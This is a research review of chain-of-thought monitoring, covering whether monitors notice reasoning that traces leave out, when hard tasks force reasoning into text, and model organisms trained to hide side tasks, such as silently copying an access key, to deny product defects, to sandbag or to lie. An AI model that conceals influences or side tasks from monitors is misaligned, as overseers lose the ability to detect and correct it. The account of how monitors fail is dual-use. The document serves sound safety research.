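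The subtraction behind GPT-5.1's −27 is too harsh, so the score doesn't show that the model did worse than chance at finding missing synonyms. The model got credit for an omission only if it named the word the testers had removed, but any word it added to a correct list counted as a false alarm. A reviewer who added one random word to every list would almost never name the right word and would have a false alarm rate of 100%, so random guessing would score far below zero. The reference list of synonyms is also incomplete, so some of the additions counted as false alarms were probably correct.

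The mechanical lists avoid the second problem, since a word either satisfies the rule or doesn't. They provide better evidence that omissions are harder to notice than visible errors, and the raw rates also support this. But the experiment is a better test of whether a model's suggestions are useful than of whether it can recognise that a list is incomplete. For a monitor that flags cases for a person to investigate, a fairer test would count any flag on an incomplete list as a catch and any flag on a complete list as a false alarm.

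### Physicians who missed both kinds equally

By contrast, physicians in a 2025 study caught omissions and objective errors at about the same rate, roughly a quarter to a third of each, according to Fox and colleagues, who cite the study as a human comparison. Joshua Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians corrected them before sending. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 participants failed to deal adequately with the errors.

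Fox and colleagues cautiously infer that the weakness on omissions may be specific to models rather than common to reviewing in general. But the participants who read moral arguments also missed omissions far more often than visible errors, which doesn't fit that explanation.

With four errors and 20 physicians, the study had only 80 chances for an error to be caught. If two of the errors were omissions, each kind had 40 chances, and the difference between the two detection rates would be uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction. The study therefore can't rule out a moderate gap, but it probably would have shown a gap as large as the one on moral arguments.

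The physicians also sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without changing a word. Someone who approves a draft after a quick look will miss an omission as easily as a wrong statement, which would hide any difference that appears under careful reading. Expertise could also matter, because a doctor has a good idea of what a reply about a particular symptom should include, while a participant judging an unfamiliar moral argument has no such list. Fox and colleagues compare only the rates at which physicians caught errors, so we can't tell how often the same physicians made unnecessary additions to sound drafts.

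In other studies that Fox and colleagues collected, people's detection rates ranged from about 25% to 92%, depending on the task and on whether they had the source document. Replacing a model with a person therefore doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will notice what is missing. However, the physician study suggests that a reviewer who already knows what to expect may not miss omissions more often than visible errors.

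### From notes to reasoning traces

The weakness on omissions probably carries over to reasoning traces, where a monitor also has no wrong statement to point to. It may be worse on traces, because they can resemble the clinical notes, on which ordinary judges did especially badly. Deleting an important sentence from a moral argument can leave a jump between steps that a careful reader could notice. A clinical note with a missing fact reads naturally, and so does a trace in which the model never thought of a drug interaction.

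The repair is harder to transfer to reasoning traces because it needs a list of what should be there. For a clinical note, the transcript supplies most of that list, since the note's purpose is to record the consultation. A reasoning trace has no equivalent source. A monitor in the invented prescription test could list every fact in the patient file, but a good trace may rightly leave out most of them, such as an old ankle injury when the reasoning is about an antibiotic.

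A simple version of Fox and colleagues' method, which checked about 62 facts per consultation without first removing the unimportant ones, wrongly flagged 98.7% of clean notes. A trace usually leaves out more than a clinical note does, so checking it against an unfiltered list of facts from the patient file would probably produce false alarms at least as often. The monitor first has to decide which facts matter to this prescription, which requires knowing about the interaction.

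The wording of each check also needs to change. Many traces begin by restating the case, including the patient's current medicines. If the monitor checks only whether the trace mentions the medicine that makes the new drug dangerous, these traces will pass even if the model never considered the two together. The clinical methods had the same problem when a fact removed from one part of the note remained in another. It would be more useful to check whether the trace considers if the new drug is safe with that medicine. This requires a list of questions about the case, which a monitor could draw up from an interaction database.

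Where no such database exists, a monitor can draft its own list before it reads the trace, as the five-step system does with the transcript. That should keep a persuasive trace from steering the monitor towards considerations the trace already covers. But the system will never check a consideration that isn't on the list, so its recall can't exceed the share of relevant considerations listed. If the monitor lists 60% of them and then recognises 80% of the gaps among those, it will catch 48% of all the gaps. Listing was the easy part in the clinical experiment because the transcript stated every fact, but with a trace, most of the misses may occur at that step.

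The method also does little to reveal unstated influences. When a patient's sex affects a diagnosis but doesn't appear in the trace, a checklist can show that it is missing. But it would also be missing from many traces where it did not affect the diagnosis. A monitor that flagged every such trace would catch the biased cases but also raise false alarms, and it could not determine from a single trace whether the diagnosis was biased.

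## Whether hard tasks force the relevant reasoning into the text

A monitor would depend less on checklists if models had to write down the relevant considerations to do hard tasks. In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that this is nearly true. On an easy task, a model can reach an answer internally and then write a justification that may omit the real reason. When a task is too hard to do internally, the model has to work through it in the text, so the reasoning behind the answer should appear there. If the most dangerous behaviour is also hard to carry out, a monitor could catch it reliably even if it missed many small influences on easy questions.

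### Why a model might have to write

The argument depends on how transformers compute. A transformer produces each token in one forward pass, which moves information through a fixed stack of layers from first to last. A result from the last layers cannot return to the first ones within that pass. The first layers can use that result only if the model writes it out as a token and reads that token on the next pass.

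Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of simple operations, each depending on the one before, that a model can complete without producing readable text. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. For example, adding four numbers has a depth of two, because the model can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums.

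Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, has a calculated upper bound of 11,662 silent reasoning steps at the longest text it accepts. Doubling the length adds only 20 steps, so a longer patient file gives the model hardly any more room for silent step-by-step reasoning. In a recurrent model, which carries an internal state from each token to the next, the bound would grow in proportion to the length of the text. A developer who switched to this design would lose much of the protection that the necessity argument offers.

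Each step is tiny, such as a single multiplication, and a model may use far fewer than the maximum. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a version of the measure that developers can calculate before training, from a model's design, training recipe and intended configuration. Either version gives an upper bound on the length of a hidden chain of reasoning but doesn't restrict its content, so a patient's sex could still sway a diagnosis in very few steps.

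In August 2025, METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. It suggested treating the trace as a scratchpad that a model uses for memory and planning, not as a narrative of everything it thought.

### Simple and complex hints

Emmons and colleagues tested the argument on Gemini models with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, later repeated the test on other companies' models. The test has three conditions. In the first, the model sees only the question. In the second, it also sees a simple hint, a metadata field that gives a wrong answer as the correct one. In the third, the metadata contains a complex hint, a rule that the model has to work out to get the wrong answer.

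A complex hint might be "(X + D) mod 4", with the letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which points to option C. Emmons and colleagues checked by hand that the Gemini models could not reliably work this out without writing out the steps.

When given a simple hint, the models chose the hinted answer much more often than they did without it, and they often did not mention the hint. They followed complex hints only slightly more often than expected by chance, and when they did, they often wrote out the working in the trace.

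The necessity argument depends on the hint being hard to use, not on the question being hard to answer. In 2025 hint experiments by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, models acknowledged hints less often on harder questions, and the traces that left the hint out were longer on average. These results don't contradict the argument, because a simple hint gives the answer away and the model doesn't have to work it out, however hard the question is.

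### Eleven models on the same test

Dhoot and colleagues tested 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and several open models. They also changed how they selected questions. A model may follow a hint simply because it doesn't know the answer, so they gave each model 60 questions that it had answered correctly at least twice in four attempts. This change roughly halved how often Gemini 2.5 Flash followed complex hints and left how often it followed simple hints almost unchanged.

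The team reported separately how often a model follows a hint and how often it conceals the hints it follows. Suppose one model follows 60 hints in 100 and conceals six of them, while another follows ten and conceals nine. The second model is harder to influence, but a monitor reading its traces would find evidence of the hint in only one of the ten cases where it followed a hint, compared with 54 of 60 for the first. In the experiment, neither rate predicted the other. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but had a mid-range concealment rate. GPT-5.5 had the highest concealment rate for simple hints but followed them only moderately often.

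The main result held up. All 11 models followed simple hints more often than chance. The rate of concealed following with simple hints, minus the rate at which models chose the same answer without a hint, ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 points for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, GPT-5.5's figure fell to 5 points, and most models were near zero. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but it almost always wrote out its working. The highest figure with complex hints was 17 points, for Qwen3.5-122B, which received a different kind of complex hint from the other models.

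This is good evidence that models rarely follow a complex hint in secret. It is weaker evidence that they disclose the hint when they do follow it, because most models followed so few hints that the estimates of concealment are very uncertain. The design also can't show why they followed so few. A model may be unable to work out the hint, or it may be less willing to act on it after reasoning openly. Inability seems less likely, since nearly every model could work out the hints when allowed to write.

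The standard for disclosure also differed between the two kinds of hint. The trace had to refer to or rely on the supplied answer for a simple hint, and show the calculation for a complex one. A trace that worked out the sum and then gave unrelated scientific reasons for option C would count as disclosure, though it would leave out the fact that the sum decided the answer.

### Where writing stops being necessary

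Dhoot and colleagues also measured directly how much models needed a trace, by comparing each model's accuracy at working out a hint with a trace and when it had to answer at once. They used five kinds of hint at three levels of difficulty. The results varied by model as much as by task. Most models could solve the small logic puzzles without a trace, but gpt-oss-120b could not. Most needed a trace to multiply large numbers, but having one improved Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 percentage points.

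A task can also take less computation than it seems to. The multiplication hints required only the remainder after dividing the product by four, which depends on just the last two digits of each number. A model that uses this shortcut has much less to compute, which may be partly why the strongest models could find the answer without writing out the steps.

For every combination of model and hint type, the rate at which models followed a hint without mentioning it never exceeded 30%, even where they could have worked out the hint silently. Models therefore often mentioned hints when they did not need to. This is welcome, but it weakens the case that models mention complex hints because they have to write out the reasoning. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made writing things out a habit, and they warn that the habit could disappear if developers trained a model against a monitor.

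The limit on what models can do without written reasoning also rises as they improve. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures tasks by how long they take humans, and finds that the length of task models can complete without written reasoning has been doubling about once a year. For software tasks with written reasoning, the doubling time is 182 days, so ability without written reasoning has been growing more slowly than overall ability. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found that leading models already do some useful computation that does not show in their written reasoning. A developer who relies on the necessity argument therefore has to measure again, for each new model, which tasks require written reasoning.

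### Flights, airlines and chains of facts

An arithmetic hint only points to an answer, whereas Duzan and Stickland (2026) tested influences that resemble ordinary context in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*. They asked seven models to make everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and added a passing remark against the option the model would otherwise have chosen. One remark was that an airline's parent company had broken wage laws. A monitor based on GPT-5 then read the trace. It was told exactly which remark to look for, but not whether the model had changed its choice.

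To make written reasoning necessary, Duzan and Stickland split the remark into a chain of facts and scattered them through the prompt. In a shortened example, the airline operates under another company's licence, that company hires a contractor for its ground handling, and the contractor was fined for withholding overtime pay. Six links were enough to make most models write out their reasoning, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed 15.

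When the model changed its choice, the monitor detected the influence in 12% of cases with the plain remark and 51% with the chain. The rate for Opus rose from 6% to 76%, while the rate for Grok 3 Mini barely changed, from 31% to 33%. In a second test, where models chose a software library, the monitor detected 84% of cases with the plain remark, and the chain made no real difference.

The necessity argument predicts the improvement on everyday choices but not the half of cases that the monitor still missed. One possible reason is that finding the fact takes many steps, while letting it tip the decision takes almost none. A model could trace the airline's connection to the fined contractor in full, then recommend the other flight because of its departure time. The monitor would see that the model knew about the fine, but not that the fine mattered. (For the Claude models, the monitor could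 read only a summary of the trace, so some misses may be due to what the summary left out.)

### A necessary trace with an unstated influence

Bürger and colleagues found clearer failures in October 2026, on tasks where the trace was demonstrably necessary. The models had to choose among ten thyroid conditions from a patient's record, among 48 illnesses from a medical interview, and among 14 Olympic sports from eight facts about an athlete. The main results are for the small open model Qwen3-8B.

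To test whether the model needed its reasoning trace, the team made the model answer immediately and measured the probability it gave to the correct answer. They counted the trace as necessary only if that probability was below 1%. This threshold ruled out traces that merely justified a correct answer the model had already settled on.

They then removed one fact at a time from the input and kept the cases where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. As with the hints in OpenAI's intervention tests, the drop is a lower bound on the share of correct answers that the fact influenced.

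On the thyroid task, the average minimum was 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry on whether there was a query about the patient's use of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The traces almost never included either fact as a reason. Many began by copying the patient's details, but the team counted a fact as disclosed only if the reasoning used it. Age and sex also influenced diagnoses from the medical interviews much more often than was disclosed in the traces. Chance could explain any failures on the Olympic task.

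A defender of the necessity argument could reply that the model needed the trace for another part of the diagnosis, and that sex influenced the answer only at the end, in a single unwritten step. Bürger and colleagues tested this for each of the two thyroid facts. They took traces the model had written without the fact in the record and found the earliest point at which its answer had settled. They then inserted the fact into the record, held the reasoning up to that point fixed, including the model's internal state, and made the model answer.

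Here, sex had only about 7% of its usual effect on the answer, and the thyroxine entry had 14%. If the model could add the influence at the end, both effects should have been close to their usual size. Most of the influence therefore worked through the reasoning in the trace, which still did not mention it.

The team offers three possible explanations and has not tested which is right:

- The fact slightly biases many steps, none of which is about the fact.
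- The model uses the fact implicitly. Normal ranges for a laboratory value can differ between men and women, so a model might apply the male range without writing that it did so because the patient is a man.
- The model reasons about the fact internally and does not write that reasoning down.

A monitor has the best chance of noticing an omission when the trace uses the missing information implicitly, because a monitor that knows the normal ranges could recognise which range the trace applied. Slight biases would leave almost nothing to find in any single trace. Unwritten reasoning would be the most worrying of the three, because it would mean a model can keep a whole line of thought out of a trace it needs for other purposes.

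These influences were harmless, and the diagnosis was correct in every scored case. The largest model had 31 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading models have. But OpenAI saw a similar pattern in GPT-6 Astra, where the patient's opinion shifted diagnoses and the traces gave seemingly independent reasons for them. OpenAI did not measure whether Astra needed its trace to reach those diagnoses.

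### What reaches the final answer

The argument that hard tasks force reasoning into the text applies only to the text in which a model works out its answer. It doesn't imply that the model will repeat its reasons to the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a study from March 2026, shows how much the final answer can leave out. Twelve open models answered multiple-choice questions that included misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a supposedly stolen answer key. For the 10,506 cases where a model chose the hinted option, the study searched the thinking text and the final answer separately for words related to the hint.

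| Hint acknowledged in the thinking text | Hint acknowledged in the final answer | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% |
| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% |

In 55.4% of all these cases, the thinking text acknowledged the hint but the answer did not. That is 63% of the 9,222 cases in which the thinking text acknowledged the hint. By model, the share of all cases ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

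In the models that omitted the hint most often, the typical answer was a single letter with no reasons. A few answers gave misleading explanations. On a question about diabetic patients with catheters, DeepSeek-R1 gave a medical argument against the hinted option in its thinking text, but its answer supported that option with a mechanism it had never mentioned in its thinking. A monitor that saw only the answer would have read a plausible medical explanation.

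The 11.8% figure is uncertain. A trace that paraphrased the hint would count as not disclosing it, while one that happened to use a word such as "pattern" or "source" would count as disclosing it. The study also assumed that the hint influenced every answer that matched it, although a model would have chosen some of those wrong answers anyway and had no influence to report.

None of these hints required calculation, yet they were acknowledged in the thinking text in about 88% of cases. This fits Dhoot and colleagues' finding that models are often open about their reasoning even when they don't have to be. It also means that a monitor that sees only final answers gains little when a task forces the model to write out its reasoning.

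### Steps a model needs and risks it can ignore

In the medical test, the model needed its trace to reach a thyroid diagnosis, whereas in the arithmetic test it needed the trace to find out what a complex hint said. Bürger and colleagues turn this difference into a scale and illustrate it with a hypothetical example of cheating on a coding task.

| What the model needs the trace for | Hypothetical cheating | Results for comparable influences |
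|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The task is easy, and the model writes the expected outputs into its code | Models often conceal simple hints |
| The task, but not the cheating | The model reasons at length, gives up and writes in the expected outputs | Age and sex affect diagnoses from interviews, with too little acknowledgement |
| Both, but with no passage devoted to the cheating | The possibility of cheating affects how the model reasons about the task | Sex and the thyroxine entry affect thyroid diagnoses, almost never with acknowledgement |
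| A long passage of reasoning about the cheating | The model has to plan a complicated way to cheat | Nearly all influence is visible with arithmetic hints, but only about half with chains of facts about airlines |

Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work once a behaviour needs a long enough passage of its own. The airline results suggest that the specific thing the monitor has to detect must also need such a passage. In that test, the monitor had to detect the decision to act on the chain, which didn't need a long passage even though the chain itself did.

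A hard task can't force a model to write out its reasoning about a consideration it skipped, because there is no such reasoning. Suppose a model has to calculate a dose of 5 milligrams per kilogram for a patient who weighs 70 kilograms, then halve it because of poor kidney function. It may need to write down 350 before it can reach 175. But it can prescribe 175 milligrams without considering whether the drug is safe with the patient's other medicines. A more complicated dose calculation would add arithmetic to the trace, but the model still wouldn't have to consider drug interactions.

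The same reasoning applies to a model that leaves out a risk on purpose, because keeping quiet about an existing flaw in a piece of software takes no planning, even though sabotaging the software may take a lot. The model could still need to write out its reasoning if it had to work out which flaws its reviewers were unlikely to find, since that might take too many steps to do silently.

Experiments directly support the claim about calculations, at least for current models and arithmetic hints. The claim about ignored risks is an inference from the argument. None of these studies measured it, because they, like OpenAI's intervention tests, scored only cases where a hint, remark or fact had changed the answer.

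Testers could check whether a hard task forces the relevant reasoning into the text by asking two questions about a patient who takes a medicine that is unsafe with drug A. The first would ask for a prescription, which a model can write without considering the interaction. The second would ask which of the patient's medicines is unsafe with drug A, which the model can answer correctly only by considering the interaction or by luck. Working out the interaction would have to take several steps, for instance from brand names to ingredients to their effects on the liver. Otherwise the model could answer the second question without writing out its reasoning.

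The testers could then make the dose calculation harder and leave the drug interaction unchanged. If the harder task forces the model to write out only the calculation, the traces should get longer while the share of traces that mention the interaction stays the same. If that share rises, longer reasoning is probably giving the model more chances to notice the risk. That would help a monitor, but the model could still miss the interaction and finish the prescription.

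## Whether models trained to leave reasoning out resemble models that do so untrained

Natural reasoning traces that leave out a relevant risk are hard to find and harder to label, so several teams have trained models to leave such risks out. These models, called model organisms, can supply thousands of cases with known answers. A monitor's score on these cases is informative only if the organisms behave as labeled, and it predicts performance in ordinary use only if their omissions resemble those of models that weren't trained to leave risks out.

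### What an organism of omission has to show

Suppose a team trains a model to prescribe drug A to patients who should not take it because of a drug interaction, and to leave that interaction out of its written reasoning. Before testing a monitor on this model, the team needs evidence on four points.

- The model actually prescribes drug A in the dangerous files. Only those runs should count, because a trace cannot omit something the model never did.
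- The trace is silent about the interaction. The team has to establish this without using the monitor under test. If a trace counted as silent whenever that monitor failed to flag it, the monitor's recall on silent traces would be zero by definition.
- The model can still do what it could do before the training. Otherwise the trace may be silent because the training damaged the model's knowledge of drugs.
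- A matched control exists, ideally a second copy with the same amount of training on the same files but with traces that discuss the interaction. Without one, a monitor could pick out the organism by the length or style of its traces.

The requirement to preserve ability matters most when the behaviour looks like failure. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, describes a test that gives a model an incentive to hide its knowledge of cybersecurity. If the model answers a question wrongly and its trace doesn't explain why, the researchers cannot tell whether it hid its knowledge or made a mistake.

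### Empty traces and irrelevant ones

Guan and colleagues also trained two simple model organisms, each about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, to test whether their evaluation suite would detect a loss of monitorability. They rewarded one for traces that made its later actions hard to predict. Its monitorability fell sharply, mostly because its traces became much shorter. Partway through training, their length levelled off, but monitorability kept falling, and some traces consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel".

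The suite passed this check, but the organism would be a poor test of whether a monitor notices omissions, because a developer could catch a one-word trace by counting words.

The other organism lost reward when its trace discussed any of three topics, including cheating on tests. Its monitorability fell in only one of the 13 evaluations, Impossible Coding Tasks, and only slightly. Guan and colleagues suspect that the three topics came up too rarely during training to have much effect. They tried few variations and make no strong claims, but the result suggests that penalizing a few topics in a trace may not make a model leave out its reasoning in general. The small drop also means this organism left out too little to be much use for testing monitors.

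The February 2026 organisms that Liu and colleagues trained to write about an unrelated puzzle produce full-length traces. The team chose puzzles that a small model, Qwen3-4B, solved 15% to 18% of the time without written reasoning and at least 92% of the time with it. A correct answer after an irrelevant trace therefore suggests that the organism solved the puzzle internally. The evidence would be stronger if those figures came from Olmo 3 7B, the larger model that the team trained to make the organisms.

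These organisms have two other weaknesses. Liu and colleagues found it hard to keep accuracy high while making the trace irrelevant. During the tests, the organism's prompt still included an instruction to reason about the unrelated puzzle, while the control's prompt contained only the question, so some of the difference between the two may come from the prompt rather than the training.

The omission is also too obvious. A monitor that reads a calendar calculation in answer to a question about ones and zeros can easily see that something is wrong. In the thyroid experiments, the traces that left out a patient's sex discussed the right patient and laboratory results, and nothing in them looked out of place. High recall on Liu and colleagues' irrelevant traces would be little evidence of high recall on traces like those.

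They built another model organism whose traces look more natural. It received the correct answer with the question and learned to write out the ordinary worked solution anyway. A reader would see relevant, competent reasoning and might not guess that the model had the answer from the start. This is closer to leaving an influence unstated, although here too the prompt asked for reasoning to support the answer.

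Reilly Haskins and colleagues built the first version of a model organism that conceals product defects from customers. The model has internal engineering data showing that a product is defective, and a customer asks whether there are any known defects. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a second team's version. When there was a defect, that version denied it in 55.6% of runs, refused or evaded the question in 27.1%, and disclosed the defect in 17.3%. A monitor reading the traces caught 39.5% of the deceptive runs.

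A second team was able to reproduce the behaviour, which is a point in the organism's favour, and the correct answer to each question is never in doubt. But testers still have to decide whether evading the question counts as concealment, and that decision affects more than a quarter of the runs with a defect. They also have to choose the right measure. The same monitor's overall accuracy was 75.4%, much higher than its 39.5% recall, because accuracy includes correct verdicts on runs in which the model concealed nothing. The recall figure is pooled, so it doesn't show how the monitor did on traces that never mention the defect.

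### Side tasks that the trace never mentions

In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (November 2026), Yong, Arnav and colleagues reported a model organism that became less open without being trained to hide anything. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on mathematical reasoning rewritten in the voices of various characters. They then gave it pairs of tasks, each made up of an ordinary main task and a side task. The monitor, GPT-5.5, received the model's trace and the prompt for the main task, and judged whether the trace contained signs of anything besides the main task.

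Yong and colleagues set the monitor to falsely flag about 5% of runs without a side task. If that rate also held in the test, the average scores imply roughly the following recall.

| Model | Average g-mean² | Approximate recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.94 | 99% |
| Organism, no instruction to hide | 0.68 | 72% |
| Organism, told to hide the side task | 0.22 | 23% |

In one example with no instruction to hide, the main task was to add the numbers from 1 to 100 and save the result. The side task was to copy a line containing an access key into another file. Each model wrote a script that did both tasks. In its trace, the original model discussed the line with the key, while the organism discussed the sum and never mentioned the key.

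This organism meets most of the conditions better than the other organisms do. The scores count only runs in which the model completed the side task, so failure at the task does not explain its silence. On one set of mathematics questions with coding side tasks, the organism completed the side task 32% of the time and the original model 35%. On a set of coding questions, both models completed nearly all of them.

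The organism's general ability suffered more. An early version scored only 1.33% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and further tuning recovered only part of the loss, raising the score to 43.33%. The control is the original model rather than a copy trained on the same problems with their original reasoning, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the character voices from that of additional training on mathematics.

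Shorter traces do not explain the whole drop, since the organism scored lower than the original model even when Yong and colleagues compared traces of similar length. Giving the monitor much more time to reason didn't close the gap either. In one comparison, where the organism was told to hide a physics side task, the extra reasoning raised its score on medium-length traces only from 0.53 to 0.56. The traces apparently lacked the evidence the monitor needed.

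This also limits what the experiment can show about monitors. The monitor saw neither the side task's instructions nor the finished script, so if a trace gave no hint of the side task, the monitor had nothing to compare it with. The score therefore measures how much the organism's traces reveal. Testers could measure whether a monitor notices what the traces leave out by also showing it the script. The monitor would then have to recognise that the script writes an access key to a file and that the trace never explains why.

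Side tasks that needed written reasoning stayed more monitorable, which fits the necessity argument. Yong and colleagues sorted physics questions by whether the model ever answered them correctly in 20 attempts without written reasoning. The organism scored 0.16 below the original model on questions answered correctly at least once, and still scored 0.07 below it on those never answered correctly. However, one success in 20 is a low bar for calling a question solvable without written reasoning.

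The team also trained an organism from a larger model, Kimi-K2.6, and tested it as an agent in 17 simulated workplaces. When it had no instruction to hide, its score approached 1 on runs with many steps and was lower on short ones. The original model scored near 1 throughout, but it mostly needed long runs to complete the side task, so it provides few short runs to compare with the organism's. Testers therefore should not assume that an organism's results on short tasks also hold for long ones.

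Asking the organism to be more open about what influenced it recovered much of the loss. Its score rose to about the original model's level on one set of science questions with hints, and above it on another. Testers could use this to make a better control, because the same model could produce both a silent trace and an open one for the same case. The two would differ less in ability and style than traces from two separately trained models. Some of the requests also asked for longer reasoning, so testers would still have to match the traces for length.

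### When the trace argues for the wrong answer

A trace can also mislead a monitor with what it contains. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used reinforcement learning to give a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, a preference, such as choosing risky options over safe ones, and gave it written principles calling for the opposite. As training went on, the model followed the principles less and wrote more arguments for why its choice complied with them, which Howe and Carroll call motivated reasoning.

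To measure how the reasoning trace affects a monitor, Howe and Carroll showed the monitor the principles and the model's answer, first without the trace and then with it. They counted the cases in which the monitor correctly flagged a violation without the trace but not with it. When the monitor was an untrained copy of the same small model, these cases became more common as the model was trained. With a more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, there were never more than two among about 60 test cases.

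An organism like this can't substitute for an organism of omission. The misleading argument is on the page, where a better monitor can find its weak point, and a trace can mislead in this way even if it is a perfectly faithful record of the model's reasoning. A better monitor can't find a weak point in a sentence that the trace doesn't contain. Yong and colleagues' monitor gained little from thinking harder, whereas Howe and Carroll largely solved their problem by switching to a stronger one. (The two experiments changed the monitor in different ways, so the contrast is only suggestive.)

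The tests should differ accordingly. For misleading arguments, testers need to count how often the trace turns a correct verdict into a wrong one. For omissions, they need to compare how often the monitor flags traces that leave reasoning out with how often it flags complete ones. Some cases need both tests. In GPT-6 Astra's health queries, for example, the traces left out the influence of the patient's opinion and also argued for the answer. A monitor could miss such a case because it didn't consider the opinion or because the argument persuaded it, and pooled recall would not distinguish between these two causes.

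### What the organism believes

Testers often describe a model organism as hiding something it knows, and *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) shows why they should check that it does know it. The paper defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. A model trained to say that the sky is green would give the same answer whether it still believed the sky was blue, had come to believe it was green, or had learned the sentence as a reflex without any belief behind it.

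Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of open model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Some teams had tested only whether the model produced the intended behaviour, as is common with password-locked models (models trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password). Others had kept the secret out of the training data, but the model could still have learned a pattern of responses without representing the secret.

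The team's own organisms had to use their hidden beliefs in new situations. One had learned to treat every user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. Asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, which requires a masculine or feminine verb form, it chose the feminine. In tests like this, where gender mattered but wasn't mentioned in the question, organisms built on Qwen 3.5 27B used the trained belief 60% of the time, and those built on the newer Qwen 3.6 27B 78% of the time. An earlier organism meant to treat the user as a woman assumed a man in 23% of cases. Organisms trained to do badly at mathematics in English reasoned about doing badly on 94% of new problems, including some that disguised the mathematics in words.

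To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, testers have to detect the lie, so their model organisms will include only lies that some method can detect. Cooney and colleagues relied mainly on the trace and discarded any run in which it gave no clear sign of the hidden belief. A judge that read the remaining traces had a balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) of 0.82. The researchers warn that this score is partly an artefact of the filter, which had removed the runs that would have been hardest for such a judge.

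The same filter would ruin a test of omissions, because it would discard every trace that leaves the belief out. Testers would have to verify the belief outside that run, as in the translation task, and then assume that the model also held it during the run. In the prescription test, they could ask the organism to write a warning leaflet for drug A. If the leaflet names the interaction, the organism knows about it, though it may not have used that knowledge when it wrote the prescription.

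A monitor that flags a missing interaction is working correctly whether or not the model knew about the interaction. But developers can't use a model organism to show that the monitor catches models that conceal what they know, unless they have verified that the organism knew what it left out.

The lie detector results also allow a comparison of trained and untrained behaviour. On models that were simply instructed to lie, three detectors that used internal activations or answer probabilities had median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained organisms, their medians were between 0.50 and 0.65. Part of that drop came from the kind of lie, because two of the detectors also failed when Cooney and colleagues instructed models to keep the same secret about gender. The third detector, which uses the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?", kept a balanced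 accuracy of 0.85 on the instructed version. Its lower score on the trained organisms therefore probably reflects the training, which suggests that two models can behave alike but differ enough internally that a detector works on only one of them.

### Comparison with models that nobody trained to be silent

Among leading models, GPT-6 Astra offers the closest comparison. Like Guan and colleagues' first organism, it became harder to monitor mainly because it wrote less, though its traces did not turn into filler words. OpenAI adds that Astra seems less inclined to write out its reasoning and less reliant on doing so. In a few environments, even Astra's long traces were less informative. There it more closely resembles Yong and colleagues' organism, which also left things out of traces of ordinary length.

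Models trained to leave reasoning out may do so for different reasons than models that do it untrained. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed Astra's decline to a jump in intelligence, not to direct pressure on its traces or changes in its architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary that quotes him, argues that capability may not be the whole explanation, because the drop was larger than the earlier trend would predict and was concentrated in tests where a model might have a reason to keep its reasoning from being read. The second reason is speculative, since those tests differ in other ways too. If Korbak is right, model organisms made by putting pressure on traces might still be useful for comparing monitors, but they would not show how models come to leave reasoning out as they become more capable.

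OpenAI has also put pressure on real models' traces by accidentally grading some of them during training. It investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research judges that the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. These findings fit the weak effect of the narrow pressure in Guan and colleagues' second organism. They also suggest that the first organism, whose training penalised informative traces in general, shows a larger effect than a small accident would have.

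Natural silence is also less consistent than trained silence. The open models in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* sometimes left a hint out of both trace and answer, but usually mentioned it in at least one of them. A monitor could therefore be given a silent trace from a model that usually mentions hints and is writing in its normal style. If an organism is silent in nearly every run, anything unusual about its writing also predicts the omission, which gives the monitor a second clue. Testers can remove this clue by drawing silent and complete traces from the same organism.

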